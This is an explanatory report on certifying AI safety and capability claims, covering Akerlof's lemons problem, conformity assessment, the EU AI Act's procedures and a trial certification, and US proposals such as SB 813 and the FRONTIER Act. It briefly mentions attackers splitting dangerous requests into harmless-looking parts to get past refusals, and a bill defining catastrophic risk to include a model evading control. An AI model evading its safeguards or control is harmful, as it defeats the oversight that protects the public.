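# Certifying the safety and capability claims of AI systems, and liability for false ones

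## What is an AI certificate, and what does it certify?

An AI certificate is a written statement, issued by a body independent of the developer, that an AI system or the organisation behind it meets specified requirements. Other industries have long relied on such statements. Independent bodies certify appliances for the American Energy Star label, and auditors certify how factories manage quality. Certification is new in AI, and most of what the public knows about an advanced system's safety comes from the company that sells it.

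Companies make safety claims, which state that a system, safeguard or practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. They also make capability claims, about what a system can or cannot do under stated test conditions. In August 2025, for example, the American company Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.1 model had responded harmlessly to 98.76% of the test requests that broke the company's usage rules, up from 97.27% for the previous version. A hospital considering buying access to the model, or a government minister, can read that figure but can do little to check it.

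Suppose a developer makes the stronger claim that its model refuses at least 99.9% of a defined class of dangerous requests. The model would then answer at most one such request in a thousand, compared with about twelve under the Claude figure. The test sets would differ, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. This example is invented, but the difficulties of certifying such a claim are real.

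### Why outsiders cannot judge the claim

The classic account of the problem is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where the seller knows whether a car is good and the buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale. Good cars and bad ones (the "lemons") then sell for the same price, so the owner of a good car has little reason to sell.

Akerlof's example shows how far this can go. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is worth more to the buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, and a buyer who cannot tell the cars apart will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than p whatever the price, so no car sells. Akerlof concluded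 that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that cheats drive out.

AI developers sell in a similar market. One company may spend months building and testing safeguards, while a competitor makes the same claim about refusal rates without doing any of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that the market for the most advanced ("frontier") systems is therefore prone to adverse selection unless credible audits let buyers see the difference.

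The buyer's disadvantage depends on what the buyer wants to know. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish "credence attributes", which outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great cost, from "Potemkin attributes", which nobody can establish without inside information. The refusal rate seems to be a credence attribute. Anyone with access to the model and a large set of well-chosen prompts could estimate it, though a single hospital is unlikely to do so. Potemkin attributes include whether the developer tested the model thoroughly before release and whether it trained the model on the prompts it later used for the test. A published score does not always help either. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which some low-quality systems match the good ones on measurable accuracy but fall short on another quality, so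 a buyer who sees only the accuracy figure cannot tell them apart.

The comparison with used cars is inexact. Akerlof's seller knows the car, whereas developers often do not fully understand their own models, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues give for outside audits. A false claim may therefore be an honest mistake, which matters if someone alleges fraud. Also, everyone who loses in Akerlof's market is a buyer or a seller, but if a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may never have bought anything. A customer's willingness to accept a doubtful claim does not settle whether the risk is acceptable to those victims.

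Developers could publish more of the evidence for their claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a transparency index on which the sector averaged 40 points out of 100 in 2025. According to the paper, a company that reports a refusal rate typically withholds the prompts and the instructions to the raters, and doesn't explain why it chose its threshold. But some of this material should stay private, because a list of the requests that got past the safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Somebody independent therefore has to examine the private evidence and report a conclusion that everyone else can use.

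Akerlof listed other institutions that arise in response to the same problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. Both work well for products like toasters, but less well where failures are rare, hidden from the customer, or too large for any refund. That leaves certification, which requires a credible certifier, a condition Akerlof set when he discussed schools that grade their pupils.

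### From claim to certificate

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which is any procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. NIST, the American government's standards institute, reduces the procedure to four questions: how the thing should perform, how we know that it does, who vouches for it, and whether it will keep performing that way.

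A standard is a published set of requirements against which an assessor can judge a system or an organisation. An assessor is any outside person or body that tests or audits a developer's systems or practices. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) uses a water pipe to explain the main choice, which is between performance and design standards. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for it, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, because these leave the manufacturer free to find a better pipe. For AI, "refuses at least 99.9%" is a performance requirement, and a rule that every developer must install a particular filter would be a design requirement.

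Their other example is a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, however strictly the laboratory applies it. A refusal test made up of single blunt questions would have the same defect if people can coax dangerous answers out of the model over a long conversation.

The assessor then tests the model against the standard and writes a report. The report provides evidence but no verdict, so someone must review it, decide whether the model meets the requirement, and sign a statement of that decision. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, reserves the word "certification" for cases where an independent party issues the statement. The certifier then carries out surveillance, repeating some of the checks at intervals, and suspends or withdraws the certificate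 if the model no longer meets the requirement.

Accreditation bodies examine the certifiers and formally recognise those that are competent, impartial and consistent. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own conformity to an international standard. In some regional and international arrangements, their peers also assess them.

The standards and assessment methods that AI certification depends on are still being developed. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), CDEI, the British government's data-ethics centre, interviewed experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature, because it needs standards and methods of assessment to exist first. Several international AI standards were still in draft at the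 time. Three years later, the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, still described external assessments as "limited and non-standardised".

### Who vouches for it

The credibility of a test can depend greatly on who runs it. ISO/IEC distinguishes assessment by the supplier (first party), by someone with a user's interest in the product (second party), and by a body independent of the supplier and without such an interest (third party).

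A developer that vouches for its own model makes a self-declaration, even if it hires a consultant whose work it controls. Anthropic's refusal rates are first-party results, and a percentage alone is not even a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense until someone compares it with a requirement.

Customers can assess an AI system themselves, and ISO/IEC puts government purchasers and consumer-protection regulators in the same group. A large bank might well test a model before buying it, but it would test for failures that would cost it money. It has little reason to find out how the model handles a request about nerve agents.

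The independent body has no stake in the sale, but NIST mentions in passing that it does have a financial interest in the assessment. How serious that conflict is depends largely on who picks and pays the body.

Carnahan and Phelps report that self-declaration is generally adequate where a failure would do little harm, where sellers of nonconforming products face suitable penalties, or where someone can remove such products from the market. The 99.9% claim fits the first condition poorly, since a single answer to the wrong person could do serious harm. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawing one that anybody can download is nearly impossible. The penalties depend on the law of false statements.

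Governments can also decide how much certification to demand. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US telecommunications and information policy agency NTIA, puts the burden of proof on those who release AI systems and treats independent evaluation as a precondition for certification. Requiring a certificate before release amounts to licensing. NTIA thought it impractical to license every AI system and noted concerns that licences would protect large incumbents from new competitors.

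### A product, a management system or a statement

Two developers may both advertise a certificate and have had quite different things certified.

A product certificate covers a particular system. In the running example, it would certify that one version of the model passed the refusal test in a named standard. It proves nothing about what the standard omits and reveals little about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging an organisation's overall risk from one component, and point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer only uses it internally.

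A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. The auditor reads the policies and procedures, compares them with a standard and checks that staff follow them. Such certificates have some value. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms were more likely to have the relevant practices and that firms with those practices performed better. But an audit of procedures doesn't establish that a given model refuses anything. A developer could test a model exactly as its procedures require, record a refusal rate of 97%, and release the model because the procedures allow it.

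An assessor can also certify that a single statement is true, since ISO/IEC includes claims among the possible objects of assessment. "Verification" confirms a claim about results already obtained, and "validation" confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. "The model refused 99.9% of these requests in March" calls for verification. "The model refuses 99.9% of such requests" also covers future requests, so a buyer who relies on it next month needs validation as well. Even a true statement may be irrelevant to the buyer, because the developer chose which one to submit. The certificate doesn't cover the developer's other claims.

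Some experts want to combine certificates, since each leaves a gap that another might fill. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) summarises the report of a working group that called for joint certificates covering both the management system and the product. The case for joint certificates seems strong in AI, because the product may change soon after the test and the buyer must then rely on the company's procedures.

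Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways any certificate can fail. It may be wrong, as when a model certified to refuse 99.9% of listed requests refuses only 95%. It may also be right but useless, as when the model does refuse 99.9% of those requests but attackers get what they want by splitting each one into harmless-looking parts. Better testing would fix the first problem, but the second requires a better standard.

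### What the 99.9% claim leaves open

Nobody could certify the developer's claim as worded. Vishwarupe and colleagues examine a similar claim, that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test collection called HarmBench. They say a checker would need the prompts, the procedure for judging answers, an identifier for the model version and the scoring rules. For the 99.9% claim, the developer and the certifier would have to specify at least the following.

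1. The model version. A product name is too loose, because a developer can update the model behind it without changing the name. The certificate needs an identifier for the exact model, and for any filters that screen its inputs and outputs.
2. The class of requests. "Chemical weapons" might take in a school question about the First World War or only requests for a synthesis route. The parties need a written definition and a rule for drawing test prompts from it, since a percentage means nothing until one knows what it is a percentage of.
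3. The test conditions. These include the number of attempts per request, the languages, the length of the conversations and the use of disguised wordings. The parties must also decide what counts as a refusal. A model that declines in its first line and then gives half the recipe has to land on one side or the other.
4. The period of validity. The certificate needs an end date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a new version or a change to the filters.

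Small differences in test conditions can change the result. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the standing instructions (the "system prompt") include safety guidance, than when customers reached it through the programming interface without those instructions. In its September report on another model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again credited the website's safety instructions with an improvement. A developer that tested on the website and sold through the interface could publish a correct figure for a product that its customers were not using. How long a result stays valid matters just as much. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

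A model that refuses every request would also pass, and none of the four items fixes this weakness in the claim. A sensible standard would also limit how often a model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly refused 0.08% of the benign requests in its test.

### Why certificates need fraud law, and fraud law needs certificates

An assessor relies largely on what the developer discloses, especially at the lower AI Assurance Levels, a scale of confidence in audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. A developer that hides its failed test runs may therefore obtain a certificate for a false claim. The certificate itself brings no penalty, and ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not, of itself, provide any legal guarantee. Deterrence has to come largely from the law of fraud, which roughly covers people who knowingly or recklessly make false statements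 on matters important to those who hear them. A court would struggle to find "our model is safe" false, because nobody has settled what would make it true. But a claim that specifies the version, the requests, the conditions and the dates is either true or false, and the test records, or a second run of the test, can provide strong evidence of which.

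## How does the European Union assess AI systems?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, requires conformity assessment for AI systems whose intended use it classes as high-risk. A company that sells software to rank job applicants, for example, will have to show that the software meets the Act's requirements. In most cases the company may do the assessment itself. Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. Nobody certifies the general-purpose models that frontier developers build.

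In the art installation RIOT, a webcam records a visitor's face as they watch a film, and the plot changes with the emotions that the software detects. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt this software and ran their own trial certification of it. Suppose a company wanted to sell such a system in the EU once the duties apply.

### Is the system high-risk?

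AI systems are high-risk under the AI Act if they serve as safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as lifts and many medical devices. Annex I lists the product laws concerned. Other systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses under eight points: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

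Emotion recognition comes under biometrics, so RIOT is high-risk even though it only alters a film. The same software would be illegal in an office or a classroom. Autischer and colleagues note that the EU banned emotion recognition in those settings in February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document its reasons and register the system. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which probably include emotion recognisers.

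The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules from 27 July 2026. It clarified that software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also moved AI in machinery from the Act's main procedure to the EU's separate law on machines.

### The documentation and the quality system

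Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before a system goes on sale, the provider must complete technical documentation showing how it meets these requirements. RIOT's maker would have to record where its training photographs came from, which groups of people they under-represent, how it tested the software, and what the tests found.

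The Act also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the measure it used, in the instructions for use. A capability claim that might otherwise appear only in advertising therefore becomes part of the material that an assessor examines.

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incidents, with named people responsible for them. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way. These companies, and somewhat larger ones called "small mid-caps", may also submit shorter technical documentation on a form that the Commission must draw up.

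### Who carries out the assessment?

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act, the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, checks its technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. No outsider has to read any of this before the system goes on sale.

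Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is a private assessor designated by a member state, audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data it needs, ask for further tests, and run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits afterwards. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years.

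The main provision, which the European Commission has put online as *Article 43*, divides the work as follows, as amended by the Omnibus.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (for example hiring, credit, education) | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
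| Biometrics, where such standards are missing, restricted, or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, when the Annex VII procedure applies | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A (for example medical devices, toys, lifts) | Whoever the law on that product requires |

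A manufacturer in the last row may assess its own product if the law governing that product allows this for companies that follow harmonised standards. The manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The European Parliament and Council added that putting AI into a product does not by itself mean the manufacturer must hire a notified body.

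A film that responds to smiles may need an outside assessor, while software that decides who gets a loan does not. According to the Act's preamble, the EU limited certifiers' role at first because they had experience with product safety but little with other kinds of AI risk. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more uses. Letting providers declare their own hiring and credit systems compliant fits poorly with the conditions under which Carnahan and Phelps thought self-declaration adequate, since a faulty system can do considerable harm before anyone notices. How well this approach works depends largely on whether authorities inspect such systems after sale and penalise providers whose declarations are wrong.

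Notified bodies need to understand the technology they assess. The Omnibus therefore introduced a list of codes that define what each body may assess. A body that assessed RIOT would need the code for emotion recognition, and presumably the one for machine learning on images and video. Generative AI and emerging technologies, including AI agents, have separate codes. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them for a transitional period, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

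Designation as a notified body doesn't guarantee good work. Notified bodies operated in Europe long before the AI Act, and one repeatedly approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

### From declaration to monitoring

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles in Europe. A purely digital product carries the mark in digital form.

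The CE mark appears both on AI systems that a notified body has examined and on those that only their makers have assessed, so a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

Before sale, the provider of an Annex III system usually registers itself and the system in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section, and critical infrastructure systems go on national registers.

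After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Commission was originally going to set a compulsory template for the plan. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. RIOT's maker might track how often visitors report that the film has misread them. If the maker then changed the software substantially, the system would need a new assessment.

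### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether 68% is appropriate for an emotion recogniser. A harmonised standard is supposed to turn such requirements into procedures and tests that an assessor can apply.

The European Commission asks one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write each standard. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews the result against the AI Act and, if satisfied, submits the standard for reference in the EU's Official Journal. The reference creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still produce evidence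 that the system falls short.

Providers may prove compliance without following harmonised standards. For most Annex III systems, this means more work and less certainty. For biometric systems, it also means losing the right to self-assess, so the people who write the standards partly determine how many biometrics companies need a notified body. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the European Commission about its review of AI standards and about how transparent and inclusive the drafting was.

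CEN and CENELEC, which work together on AI, missed their original 2025 target for drafting the standards and then shortened the procedure. Members normally comment on a draft in an "enquiry" and later take a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the vote if the enquiry went well and deal with outstanding comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. Standards will come out sooner, but the first editions will leave some known objections unresolved.

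In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems in every sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. At the time of the announcement, CEN and CENELEC had yet to finish the other standards in the set, which are meant to cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things.

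EN 18286 would probably not be enough to let RIOT's maker assess its own system. Under Article 43, self-assessment depends on standards for the requirements on the system in Articles 8 to 15, but EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still need a notified body, because no harmonised standard yet defined what its emotion recogniser had to achieve.

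The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. These specifications create the same presumption as standards do, and they also let biometric providers choose internal control. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council said that common specifications were also late.

### Why the dates moved

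The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Companies would have had to prove compliance without most of the standards and, in some countries, without the authorities meant to supervise them. The Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as RIOT, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

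The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties, which generally do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without the assessment that a competitor launching a month later would need. The size of this advantage depends on how long an AI product can remain competitive without a significant change, which for many will not be long.

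### A trial certification

Autischer and colleagues tried out part of the process in advance, using an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire about a system's trustworthiness, covering fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. For lack of time, they assessed only reliability and fairness, although other areas carried comparable risk.

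The software behind RIOT was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it. Their baseline version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right on 53.88% of the validation images, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In further tests, however, its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the possible answers, was 1.38. Giving each emotion exactly 25% would produce an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.386, so the baseline hardly preferred its chosen answer to the others.

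The researchers concluded that the model was not dependable and that a certifier who read only the accuracy figures would have missed this. The second conclusion is the stronger one. A model can pick the right answer by a small margin, and the method used to train the baseline didn't require its scores to behave like probabilities, so low confidence may reflect the scale of the scores as much as the quality of the answers.

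The baseline's data also lacked records of age, sex or race, so the researchers could not assess its fairness. They added photographs and labels, and built a larger model. It reached 68.19% accuracy, above their minimum of 60%, with an average confidence of 78.7%. Accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men, and by at most 7.85 points between racial groups. The researchers judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

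That verdict looks generous in places. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger visitors. The researchers could not find more training images of older people and noted that they were not the installation's main audience, but accepted that other uses would require a fix. The new model also seems overconfident, since its average confidence was about ten points higher than its accuracy. The people who decided whether these results were good enough were the same people who had built the system.

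Even a flawless result would not have made the system legally compliant, as Autischer and colleagues acknowledge. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and nobody had published one for the Act when they wrote. A company would also have needed a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal declaration. However carefully it assessed itself, it would have had to use a notified body because there were no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply.

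The exercise still helped the researchers find and reduce weaknesses in the data and the model, and it gave them much of the evidence an outside assessor would want.

### Why general-purpose models have no certificate

The developer that claims its model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests could not take the model through this procedure, because the Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

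Providers of the most capable models must do more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The evaluation must include having testers try to defeat the model's safeguards. A refusal test could form part of this work, but it would not lead to a CE mark or a certificate, and no notified body would check it.

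Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to using independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means. The code also carries less weight than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament and Council, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

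Conformity assessment does apply when someone uses the model in a high-risk system. A company that built software on the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first would have to assess that software, and would need evidence about the model. The Omnibus provides for a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access it will give. If a frontier developer built an emotion recogniser on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would be responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission would have to delegate the work to a notified body, and the developer would pay that body.

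The EU relies on supervision for the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties with fines, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents do not establish compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office could therefore run its own version of the 99.9% test, although it would use the result to enforce the law rather than to give buyers a certificate. By early October 2026 the Commission had held these powers for about two months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

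## Who checks frontier developers under American law?

The European Union has a public supervisor for frontier models, while American lawmakers have mostly turned to private assessors, although few of their laws yet require anything of developers. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are private assessors that a government designates or licenses. California will designate IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A federal bill would require outside checks for the largest developers, but Congress had not passed it by December 2026.

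### Regulation by competing private bodies

Much of the thinking behind these measures comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argued that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They proposed that government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require each AI company to hire one. Each regulator would choose its own methods, and government would judge it by its results.

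Two licensed bodies might check the developer's claim of a 99.9% refusal rate differently. One might send the model thousands of test requests, while the other might sample real conversations for dangerous answers that got through. The body with the cheaper or more reliable method should win customers, and government would not need to rewrite its rules whenever methods improved. Europe's standards have been late, which makes this flexibility attractive, since an official method can be out of date by the time it is published.

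The plan depends on government being able to see the outcome. An inspector can measure what comes out of a factory chimney, but a chemical attack planned with a model's help should almost never happen, so a verifier's clean record proves little. Suppose a verifier oversees five developers for four years without a catastrophe. Even if each developer had a 14% chance of causing one every year, the verifier would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through those four years without one (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Government would therefore have to judge the verifier's methods before anything went wrong, which requires much of the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark thought government lacked.

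### Certification in return for a liability shield

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed voluntary certification by licensed private bodies in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims over injuries and losses) when a customer's misuse of their model caused the harm. If a customer used the model to build a weapon, for example, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. A developer would lose this protection if it had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

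Ball's proposal addresses a problem for developers, who cannot easily find out in advance how much testing would satisfy courts and juries. Courts decide cases one at a time, often years after the harm, and juries in different states may expect different precautions. A certifier could tell developers how much testing to do and change the requirements as the technology changed. The public would gain an outside examination that developers might otherwise refuse.

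But the victims never agreed to the exchange. The shield also weakens a developer's reason to do more than the certifier requires. Suppose the certifier requires a refusal rate of 99.9%, and the developer could reach 99.99% for $2 million, preventing harms for which courts would make it pay $5 million without the shield. A developer exposed to lawsuits would gain $3 million by improving the model, while a protected one would save $2 million by leaving it alone. The certifier could raise its requirement, but the developer is likely to learn of the possible improvement first.

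How much victims would lose under the liability shield depends on how often tort suits would otherwise succeed. After an attack, the injured might struggle to show which model the attacker used, or that the developer's carelessness made a difference. If most suits would fail anyway, the shield takes little from victims, but it also gives developers little reason to seek certification. A shield that blocked many successful suits could still be worthwhile if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does, but there is little evidence either way for frontier AI.

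An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have helped certified AI developers defend themselves against claims for personal injury and property damage. The legislature removed this protection before passing the bill.

### What the states have enacted

California's state senate approved the final version of SB 813 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. An essay published that August by LawAI, a legal research institute, had described the bill as having failed. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and what they must show. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses.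 It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An existing California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 813 creates a group of people qualified to check whether developers follow these rules, but it expressly states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary.

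IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, changes in their funding or governance that bear on their independence, and changes to the information in their applications. The law doesn't require them to tell the state what they found at any developer.

An audit carried out under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A developer could therefore show a jury that it had hired an auditor, but the jury could still find it careless. The clause also covers audits with bad findings, which the plaintiff would presumably want the jury to see, so a cautious developer might prefer not to commission an audit. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

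A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry helps buyers and officials find out who offers audits. Registration is a more modest step than designation as an IVO, which is meant to show that the state has examined an auditor's competence and independence.

Connecticut has a pilot programme that allows up to five IVOs. With so few verifiers, the results should be easier to study, but they cannot show much about how competition would work in a larger market.

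Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028. The developer in the running example would never have to use one of California's IVOs, but it would need an audit every year if the Illinois law covered it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would introduce two mandatory national checks. The table compares them with California and Illinois law.

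| Measure | Who is covered | What is checked | Who checks | How often | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Any developer that volunteers | The risks of an AI system, or the controls needed to comply with state law | A state-designated IVO | When the developer asks | An audit under an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Subject of an annual audit | An outside auditor | Annually from 2028 | Compulsory |
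| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Large frontier developers | Whether the developer follows its own framework | A qualified third party | Annually | Compulsory, with a published report |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (proposed) | Very large frontier developers | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | A federally licensed IVO | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Compulsory, with a published report and a written response |

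### Which developers would the FRONTIER Act cover?

The bill applies to companies that have trained or started to train a "frontier model". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

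A frontier developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates, determine how much outside checking it must accept. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue of more than $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" one, with revenue of more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, must do the same and also hire an IVO.

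Because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test, some powerful developers would face fewer checks under the bill. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion would be exempt from the adequacy assessment, and one with almost no sales would also be exempt from the compliance audit. Revenue may indicate whether a company can afford an assessor, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, particularly if the company uses the model only internally.

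The Commerce Department official in charge, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise all these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore adjust the rules if ordinary models came to use more than 10²⁶ operations. But if better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the thresholds.

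The bill covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to create or release a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading control. Help with a weapon does not count if the same information is publicly available. A hospital that wants to know whether a model gives accurate medical advice would therefore learn little from these checks.

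### The annual compliance audit

If the developer with the 99.9% claim qualifies as very large, it would have to publish a framework within a year of the bill becoming law. The framework would explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, tests for them, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model from theft. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework. The developer would have to follow it and hire a third party each year to check whether it had done so.

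The auditor would need experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to provide the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it had published in redacted form. For security, the developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and could restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions may be reasonable for instructions on defeating a safeguard, but they also make it harder for an auditor to compare a statement from March with a file seen in January.

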